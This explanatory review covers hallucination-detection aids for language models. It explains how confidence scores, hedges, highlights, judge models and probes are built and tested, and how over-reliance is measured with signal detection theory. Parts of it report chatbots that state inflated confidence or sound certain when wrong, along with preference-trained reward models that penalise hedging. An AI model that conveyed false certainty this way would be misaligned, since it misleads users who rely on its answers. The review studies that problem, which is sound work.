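# Do hallucination-detection aids help people judge when to trust a language model's answer, and how should such aids be tested?

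## What the aids show and how reliance is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent prose on almost any subject, but some of it is false. A *hallucination* is content in a model's answer that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. True and false passages often read alike, so developers and researchers have built displays to warn the user, such as confidence scores, hedged wording, highlighted phrases, and another model's rating of the answer. A *detection aid* is any display meant to mark which answers, or parts of answers, may be wrong.

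An aid can use an accurate detector and be well liked without improving users' decisions. Research on these aids therefore has to distinguish between the detector's accuracy, users' opinion of the display and the quality of their decisions.

### One wrong answer, with and without a warning

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin asked a commercial chatbot for an incorrect, encyclopedia-style answer about who designed Hearst Castle, the Californian estate of the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst. The architect was Julia Morgan, but the chatbot named a little-known Italian immigrant, Giancarlo Fabbroni. It said that Hearst discovered him in 1915, that he worked nights and weekends on the plans and died penniless in Italy, and that his few surviving drawings now sell for millions at auction. A careful reader might notice that the answer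 puts Fabbroni in "Wright's shadow" without mentioning a Wright anywhere else, but little else in the prose reveals the error.

The simplest aid is a percentage under the answer, such as "Confidence: 30%". This is a *confidence signal*, which is a number, label or phrase for how likely the answer is to be right. If the answering model produces the signal itself, it is also a *self-assessment*. People disagree about what a percentage measures, even though it looks exact. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed several designs to eight chatbot users. Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations within one interview.

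A hedge puts the signal in the text of the answer. One design from Warren and colleagues marked low confidence with the sentence "I can't confirm this information", which could go before the Fabbroni story without any change to the interface. A coloured highlight can mark specific words, so it might turn the architect's name red and leave most of the paragraph plain. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used strong red for "uncertain" words and pale pink for "slightly uncertain" ones, based on the probability the model had given each word.

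A *meta-evaluation signal* is a judgement about the answer from a further check, which can use a second model or compare repeated answers to the same question. A second model's verdict might be "Another model found no architect of this name".

The last aid is a general warning, such as the one Bo and colleagues used, which began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". The user would see the same warning under the answer that correctly names Julia Morgan, so it doesn't indicate which answer is wrong. If it makes users more discerning, that has to come from their own checking or closer reading.

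The other aids do try to identify wrong answers, and they can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a warning on a right answer, such as marking Julia Morgan's name in red. A *miss* is a failure to warn about a wrong answer, such as labeling the Fabbroni story "high confidence" or leaving it unmarked.

### The usual experiment

To find out how an aid affects people's decisions, researchers show participants answers without telling them which are correct, and record what they do with each one. Pak and colleagues gave students a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions. For 120 of them, a simulated chatbot answered each question first, giving 21 correct answers and nine hallucinations. Each hallucination matched one of the four options, so that the researchers could see who had followed it. These students rated the chatbot's expertise, the quality of the response and their trust, and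 then gave their own answer. Researchers testing a detection aid would show the same answers to two groups, one with the aid and one without it.

Every decision in such an experiment falls into one of four cells.

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | appropriate reliance | under-reliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | over-reliance | appropriate reliance |

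*Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong answer, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a right one. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A student who accepts the wrong answer, Fabbroni, over-relies. A student who is so wary of chatbots that she rejects the right answer, Julia Morgan, under-relies. An aid that makes many students this wary does harm, even if none of them accept Fabbroni any more.

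The table leaves out what the person thought beforehand. Someone who already knew about Julia Morgan and then reads her name in the chatbot's answer has agreed with the chatbot without relying on it. Many researchers therefore ask each question before and after the participant sees the model's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's behaviour, and 20 of them used two or more steps. Bo and colleagues also chose this design, partly because paid participants who see the advice together with the question have little incentive to think for themselves, which can artificially inflate over-reliance. They then counted only cases where the first answer differed from the advice, because only then did participants have to choose between the two.

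Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's gives a cleaner measure, but people tend to keep an answer they have just committed to. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets on human decisions with AI advice, from skin cancer diagnosis to fake hotel reviews. When the person and the AI disagreed at first, people adopted the AI's judgement in only 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. A user who asks a chatbot who built Hearst Castle because she has no idea has no first answer to defend, so her situation is closer to the one-step quiz. Rates of over-reliance from the two designs therefore don't measure the same thing and shouldn't be compared directly.

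Two artificial aids are useful in these experiments. A *sham aid* looks like the real one but carries no information about correctness. One condition that Berger and colleagues reanalysed from the hotel-review study used such a sham, pairing the machine's prediction with a random heatmap. A *perfect aid* uses the known correct answers to mark every wrong answer and no right ones. No deployed product could do this, but testing a perfect aid shows the most that a given interface could achieve.

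### Trust, agreement and accuracy are different outcomes

Many studies measure something easier than the four cells. Trust ratings are the most tempting because they take only one question at the end of a session. But they measure an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with a particular answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. In a study by Pak and colleagues, students whose chatbot added phrases such as "with respect" to its answers chose the hallucinated option less often than students with a neutral chatbot, but their average trust was not significantly lower (5.69 against 6.03 on a ten-step scale).

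Higher trust is an improvement only if it leads people to accept more right answers rather than more wrong ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that a warmer chatbot raised users' agreement with its incorrect answers, which a trust questionnaire could easily have recorded as an improvement.

Agreement rates at least record behaviour. Raees and Papangelis found two common versions: how often people's final decision matches the AI's, and how often people change their first decision after seeing the advice. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise formally separates the probability that a person follows the recommendation from the person's difficulty in telling good cases from bad.

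Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, was the most common objective measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, used in 16 of the 22 studies. It matters to the user, but it depends on the model's quality and the person's own knowledge as well as on how well the person judges the model. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time scores 80% without exercising any judgement. Someone who rightly rejects Fabbroni but guesses Frank Lloyd Wright instead scores nothing. When accuracy stays about the same under every display, as it did in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), accuracy alone is not enough to rule out that people accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones, with the two effects cancelling out.

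*Verification* is a stage between doubting an answer and rejecting it. It means checking the answer against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate scepticism, verification and reliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. This omission matters for detection aids because a warning may work only on people who are willing to check. Yazan and colleagues found that some users always fact-check and others never do.

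### Calibration and discrimination

Tests need to measure the aid as well as the user. A confidence signal can have good calibration but worthless discrimination, or the reverse. *Calibration* is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a chatbot attaches "80%" to a hundred answers and eighty are right, its signal is perfectly calibrated for those answers. *Discrimination* is how well a signal, or a person, separates right answers from wrong ones.

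In the earlier example, all hundred answers have the same 80% beneath them, whether right or wrong. The label doesn't help a user who has time to check twenty answers decide which ones. If she picks at random, she can expect to find four of the twenty errors, as many as she would with no signal.

If the signal instead showed 60% for every right answer and 40% for every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, since all of the answers at 60% would be right and none of those at 40% would be. But it would be ideal for choosing what to check, because she could check the twenty answers at 40% and find all twenty errors.

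Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that a model can score perfectly on expected calibration error with no ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This standard score averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers. Software can correct poor calibration afterwards by mapping the stated numbers onto better ones, so that 60% becomes 100% in the example. But if the signal is 80% for every answer, remapping cannot separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

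Calibration is still useful, for example to a person deciding whether to act on a single answer they can't check. That person would want answers scored at 80% confidence to be correct about 80% of the time.

### Sensitivity and criterion

People, like signals, can be better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also differ in their *response criterion*, their general readiness to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studying perception under uncertainty, puts a separate number on each. It needs only two rates:

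- A1, the share of right answers that people accept;
- A0, the share of wrong answers that people accept.

Under-reliance is then 1 − A1 and over-reliance is A0. The two measures are

d' = z(A1) − z(A0)

c = −(z(A1) + z(A0)) / 2

The function z converts a share into the point on the bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The same change in share moves z further when the share is near 0 or 1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 moves z almost four times as far as a rise from 0.50 to 0.58, which reflects how hard it is to remove the last few mistakes.

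The formulas assume that each answer gives the reader some impression of how believable it is. Right answers seem more believable on average, but impressions vary, so right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, which are assumed to have equal width. The sensitivity d' is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, the definition that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for decisions with an automated aid. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the reader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The reader accepts every answer above some threshold of believability, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres of the curves. The value of c is negative for readers who accept answers readily and positive for those who are reluctant to accept them.

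In an invented example, people without an aid accept 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. One group then gets an aid that makes them more suspicious of every answer, and another gets an aid that makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| | A1 | A0 | d' | c | Correct decisions if 80% of answers are right | Correct decisions if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
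| No aid | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.90 | 78% | 60% |
| Suspicion | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.77 | −0.39 | 72% | 64% |
| Discernment | 0.96 | 0.50 | 1.75 | −0.88 | 87% | 73% |

Both aids cut over-reliance from 70% to 50%, but the suspicious group now also rejects more correct answers. Its d' has barely changed, and nearly the whole effect is in c. In the discerning group, d' has more than doubled and c has hardly changed. Reporting only over-reliance would make the two aids look equally good.

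In the last two columns, a decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. By that measure, the suspicion aid looks helpful when half the answers are wrong and harmful when a fifth are. Bo and colleagues had good design reasons for giving right and wrong advice equally often on their multiple-choice task, but a gain in overall correct decisions with that mix may not carry over to a model that is usually right.

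The overall score can also mislead in the opposite direction, because accepting advice indiscriminately raises it when most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of AI advice and by 3.8 points with another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on following advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. This looks much more like a greater willingness to accept advice in general than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

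A shift in criterion can help. The pooled rates from Berger and colleagues, 34% and 20%, give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means that people discriminated poorly and were also reluctant to change their minds. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, which is close to chance. Those people would have done better by accepting more advice, even if their judgement had not improved. The best criterion depends on how often the model is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

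Papers differ in what they count as a hit. Berger and colleagues call A1 the "hit rate" and A0 the "false-alarm rate", so their false alarm is a person's acceptance of wrong advice, not a detector's warning about a right answer. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, count a person's correction of an error as a hit. If correcting an answer counts as rejecting it, this leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c. They also warn that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and they would include true but surprising statements alongside the errors.

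Pak and colleagues give hits of 0.64 and false alarms of 0.25 for their neutral chatbot. These appear to be shares of all the quiz questions, so reading them as A1 and A0 could mislead, because A1 and A0 are calculated separately for right and wrong answers.

In a small sample, a participant may accept every wrong answer, for example nine out of nine. A0 is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues recommend, adds one half to the number of acceptances and one to the total, so nine out of nine becomes 9.5 out of 10, or 0.95. This makes z finite, but the estimate is still based on only nine answers, and one more rejection would lower the corrected rate to 0.85 and z from about 1.64 to 1.04.

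## How detectors work and how often they are wrong

Every display that singles out particular answers relies on a detector, a program that scores each answer by how likely it is to be wrong. The product shows the user either the score itself or a warning when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds at once. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank answers, so badly calibrated scores can still do well on it.

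Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results and found that AUROCs on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for each candidate before choosing. A low probability for the chosen token means that the model had serious alternatives. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) tested two ways of turning these probabilities into a score for a whole answer. One is the geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The other is the lowest probability in the answer. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.55 and the minimum is 0.2. The minimum makes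 sense when a single token carries the fact, such as a surname or a year.

These scores require almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. But some commercial services don't provide all of them. For *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested five candidates per token from GPT-5.4 but received only one.

Token probabilities also reflect how an answer is worded, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. A model can split probability between two phrasings of the same true answer, or give a false name a probability close to 1. Step-by-step reasoning makes this worse. If the model has already written "the answer should be C", the probability of C on the final line mostly reflects that sentence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*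 and dropped their plan to score token probabilities against the correct answers.

### Stated confidence

A developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer. Michael and colleagues did this with 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended on difficulty. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers asked each model to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They used US life tables to find the true probability. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but much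 less than accuracy did, as is usual in people. The stated probabilities are therefore most inflated on the hardest questions, where users most need a warning.

Models designed to reason at length did better on this task. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. The other models gave their confidence as a multiple of five 91% of the time.

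These were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and results for newer ones are mixed. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Nearly all of its confidence ratings were between 90 and 100, so a warning set to appear below 90 would almost never appear. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger on research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 87 open conjectures in geometry to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Its average stated probability of success was 62%, but it resolved only 10% of them.

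Training can lower a model's inflated confidence scores. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training a model on confidence targets adjusted to its real accuracy cut its calibration error by 0.27 but did not change its discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

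### Disagreement among repeated answers

Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A detector can ask it ten times and measure how much the answers differ. Comparing the exact words would count "Julia Morgan" and "The architect was Julia Morgan" as a disagreement. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by first sorting the answers into groups with the same meaning, often with a second, smaller model that judges whether two answers imply each other. It then computes

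SE = −Σ p(C) ln p(C)

where p(C) is the share of answers in group C. Suppose that ten answers about Hearst Castle name Morgan seven times, Fabbroni twice and Frank Lloyd Wright once. The entropy is then 0.80. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30.

This score applies to the question as a whole, so the user would see the same 0.80 whether the product displayed one of the two Fabbroni answers or a Morgan answer. Other scores compare the displayed answer with each of the alternatives, which would give Fabbroni a worse score than Morgan. All of these methods multiply the computation needed to answer, and they work only if the model's errors vary.

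### A second model as judge

A judge model reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict. Bouchard and Chauhan allowed three verdicts, "Correct", "Incorrect" and "I am not sure", and scored them 1, 0 and 0.5. Their judges did worse than detectors based on token probabilities and repeated answers on all six datasets. On one set of arithmetic problems, the better judge reached an AUROC of 0.51, against 0.88 for semantic entropy. But the judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and a current model would probably do much better on arithmetic.

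Shared errors are a more lasting problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors. A judge model misses an error when it would have given the same wrong answer, and it raises a false alarm when it is wrong and the first model was right.

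Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the risk in a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If a model and its judge each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 within model families, using one type of classifier on the models' internal states. That correlation would raise the share both accept to 9.8%. Choosing a judge from another developer's family lowered the correlation to 0.26, which in this example reduces the share only to 8.2%. A judge from the same family that accepts half as many false claims would reduce it to 6.3%. Across the 15 models they measured,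 pairing models from different families made little consistent difference to the share of false claims that both accepted.

Adding judges helps less than it would if they were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items.

### Checking sentences against a source

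In many products, the model answers from retrieved documents, and a detector can compare the answer with them. One method in *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) finds the retrieved document that best supports each sentence of the answer, then scores the whole answer by its least supported sentence, so a single invented detail is enough to flag the answer.

Some products give one score for the whole answer, and others highlight suspicious passages. The system in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) also links each claim to the evidence for or against it. It checks each claim against short, overlapping pieces of the source before checking it against the whole, because a judge model that reads a long document in one pass can miss a subtle contradiction.

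The detector in *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.79 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from documents, and 0.88 when it was asked specifically about faithfulness to the source. The labels used to compute such scores can also be wrong. One answer labelled as free of hallucination added the phrase "which killed 224 people", a figure that appears nowhere in the source and that the judge had missed.

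A source check can catch an error however confident the model is, provided that the documents cover the point and are right about it. It will flag a true statement that the model added from memory. That flag is correct if the answer is supposed to rest on the source, but it is a false alarm if the user only wants to know what is true.

### Classifiers trained on internal states

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can record these numbers for answers already labelled right or wrong, then train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs the model's internal numbers, which outsiders can get only if the model has been openly released.

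A high score on the HaluEval benchmark is weak evidence that a probe has found anything about truth, because the benchmark's wrong answers are worded differently from its right ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe scores of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. But Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, scored 0.98 on HaluEval with a method that compares only the wording of the answers, not a model's internal states.

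Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested 22 detection methods on two collections of answers that models had written freely. On one, the best probes reached 0.91, while the methods that needed no labelled examples stayed near chance. On the other, RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The much better RAGTruth results in *Just Ask Jev* come from a different sample and a different model, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that errors about a document are easier to find by reading the document than by examining the model that made them.

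### Errors that the model repeats

Token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers all measure the model's uncertainty, so they have trouble detecting an error that the model makes every time.

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) asked four models each question three times and tested whether disagreement among the answers signaled an error. One model, asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, answered baseball all three times, but he plays football. Asked who composed *The Mission*, a model answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, when the correct answer is Ennio Morricone. Disagreement separated errors that varied like this from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. For errors where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, near or below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

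The researchers point out that part of this gap is circular, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the same sorting but detected errors by measuring how much the full responses differed in wording and meaning. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained for every model and dataset.

Average scores hide how poorly the detector catches repeated errors. On one set of trivia questions, its overall AUROC for a model called LLaDA was 0.61. This is a weighted average of 0.51 on repeated errors, which made up 77% of the total, and 0.96 on the rest. For another model, Dream, only 30% of errors on the same dataset were repeated, and the average, weighted in the same way, is about 0.77. The detector scores higher on Dream mainly because a larger share of Dream's errors are ones it can catch.

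*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, which required all 15 further answers to repeat the error. These are its AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
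| Probe trained on other questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy scores below 0.5 because a repeated error has zero entropy, while some right answers vary a little and so look more suspicious. Larger models made fewer errors that varied from answer to answer, but they made as many repeated errors or slightly more. Pawar and colleagues found the same weakness in more recent models. Depending on the dataset, all ten answers had the same meaning for between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations.

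The last row of the table shows that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. This seems at odds with what Kim and colleagues found about shared errors, but the 9.6% figure includes cases in which the second model was right, which they excluded. The questions were also open-ended, so there were many more ways to be wrong. A second model can catch many repeated errors, but its approval is weak evidence on questions that are hard for both models.

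### Results change with the model and the subject

No detector is best on every task. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, the lowest token probability did very well on one set of factual questions but ranked near the bottom on school mathematics. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 methods on seven datasets and also found that none was best overall. Performance also depended on which model wrote the answer. One method that compares repeated answers for similarity scored 0.47 (worse than guessing) on financial summaries by GPT-4.1-mini and 0.75 on those by GPT-5.4.

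In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.88 on trivia questions but 0.69 on medical questions with the same small Llama model. Detectors trained on labelled examples may also do worse when users' questions don't resemble those examples. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It scored 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on and 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A company that picks a detector by its published score therefore knows little about how it will perform with the company's own model and users' questions.

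### The cost of withholding doubtful answers

A product could also withhold any answer with a low score. Yona and colleagues simulated this with 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble those of real models, then adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. Raising the threshold until errors fell from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

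Even when confidence scores are well calibrated, withholding low-scoring answers can discard correct ones, because right and wrong answers can have the same score. Withholding 100 answers with a calibrated confidence of 60% would avoid about 40 errors but also discard about 60 correct answers.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those that get no answer. Out of 1,000 questions, the user would see about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 12% of the answers she sees would be wrong. With the same two distributions, getting errors down to 5% of the answers shown would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers.

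A model withholds fewer right answers when its detector is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues estimate that about 28% of right answers are lost at an AUROC of 0.85, and that the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The exact numbers depend on the simulated distributions, and the argument concerns models that answer from memory, without search. Yona and colleagues conclude that models should give doubtful answers with an honest hedge instead of withholding them.

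### Why most warnings can be false alarms

Showing the answer with a flag avoids this loss, but the user then has to decide how much to trust the flag. The right amount of trust depends on how often the model is wrong. For example, a detector might check 1,000 answers, catch 80% of the errors and wrongly flag 10% of the right answers.

| | 10% of answers are wrong | 2% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
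| Wrong answers flagged | 80 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 90 of 900 | 98 of 980 |
| Flags that are correct | 80 of 170 (47%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 4 of 886 (0.45%) |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but a smaller share of its flags are correct in the second because there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to flag by mistake. This detector is better than most real ones. If its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 and the same rate of false alarms would catch only about 44% of errors, and about 8% of its flags in the second column would be correct.

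A user who checks every flag from the 2% model finds nothing wrong six times out of seven, so she may well learn to ignore the flags. But a flagged answer is still about 31 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one. She finds one error for every seven flagged answers she checks, compared with one for every fifty answers checked at random. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be for her. If she ignores the flags, she accepts all 20 errors, as she would without the aid, rather than four.

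Someone who learned to dismiss flags on easy questions, where 14% of flags were correct, may also keep dismissing them on a harder subject, where 47% are correct. Improving the model can also make people's habits outdated, because when the model makes fewer errors, a larger share of the flags are false alarms, even if the detector stays the same.

A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the detector misses more errors. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if the detector flagged 1% of right answers instead of 10%, about 46% of its flags would be correct for a model that gets 2% of its answers wrong, but it would catch only 42% of the errors. Developers have to weigh missed errors against false alarms, which may lead users to stop reading the flags.

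Experiments with equal numbers of right and wrong answers can miss this problem. If 500 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the original detector would flag 450, and 400 of those flags would be correct, so participants would have little reason to start ignoring them.

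## Confidence put into words: two experiments on hedged answers

A hedge is harder to overlook than a label in the margin, because it is part of the answer. But a phrase is less exact than a number, and Warren and colleagues note that people interpret "very confident" in widely different ways.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedged wording changes what people do. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether wording can convey the model's own confidence to the reader. Both experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, which are now old.

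### Plain answers read as confident ones

Models seldom hedge unless asked. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude-2. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of the answers contained any phrase of certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such phrases, most of the models used confident ones more often than doubtful ones. Confident answers were right more often than hedged answers (53% against 32%), so the wording carried some information, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

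The researchers then had 25 people play a trivia game about obscure capital cities. The players saw only the opening words of a chatbot's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on answers with openings such as "I'm certain it's" about 90% of the time and on answers with hedged openings about 10% of the time. They also relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, so a model that almost never hedges seems sure of nearly everything.

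Zhou and colleagues trace this habit to training on human preferences. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot so its answers score well. One public reward model gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human choices used to train it showed a much smaller bias, with hedges appearing in 5.0% of the texts people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose.

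Newer models still tend to sound certain. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined explanations by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the model, 35–50% of the explanations contained confident phrases and 24–48% contained hedges. Some of the prompts asked for a level of certainty, so these figures don't show how often the models hedge unprompted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites other recent work in which models hedged little and used hedging words inconsistently.

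### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim and colleagues asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople couldn't answer. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone could use any other source.

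One group saw the answers unchanged. For the other two, the researchers added a hedge to half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The rest of the text stayed the same. The table combines the main results of *I'm Not Sure, But…* with the paper's split by right and wrong answers.

| | No AI | Plain answers | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
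|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 94 | 92 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Matched the AI when it was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 35.3% | 67.0% | 59.9% | 52.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Reported searching the internet | 92.9% | 19.1% | 23.2% | 27.0% |

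First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement and confidence compared with plain answers, and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges moved all three in the same direction, but not significantly. People without AI still did best. Nearly all of them ran their own searches, while most people with AI answers did not, even though half of those answers were wrong.

The evidence on checking is mixed. Reported searching did not differ significantly among the three groups that saw AI answers. But within the first-person group, people reported searching 34% of the time when the answer was hedged and 23% when it was not. Reports of checking may also be unreliable, because people said they had read the linked sources for 64–72% of the answers but clicked a link for only 31–35%. One participant said that a link's title could be enough.

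The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong and was in effect a sham aid. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group shows the effect of hedging. The acceptance rates come from the paper, and the last two columns give the sensitivity and criterion calculated from them.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
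|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

A hedge made people more reluctant to accept the answer but no better at judging it. When the answer was right, a first-person hedge lowered acceptance by three percentage points and an impersonal one by nearly twelve.

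That drawback matters more with a better model. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people in the impersonal group were correct on 64% of unhedged answers and 66% of hedged ones. If the model had been right 80% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have been correct on 82% of unhedged answers and 76% of hedged ones.

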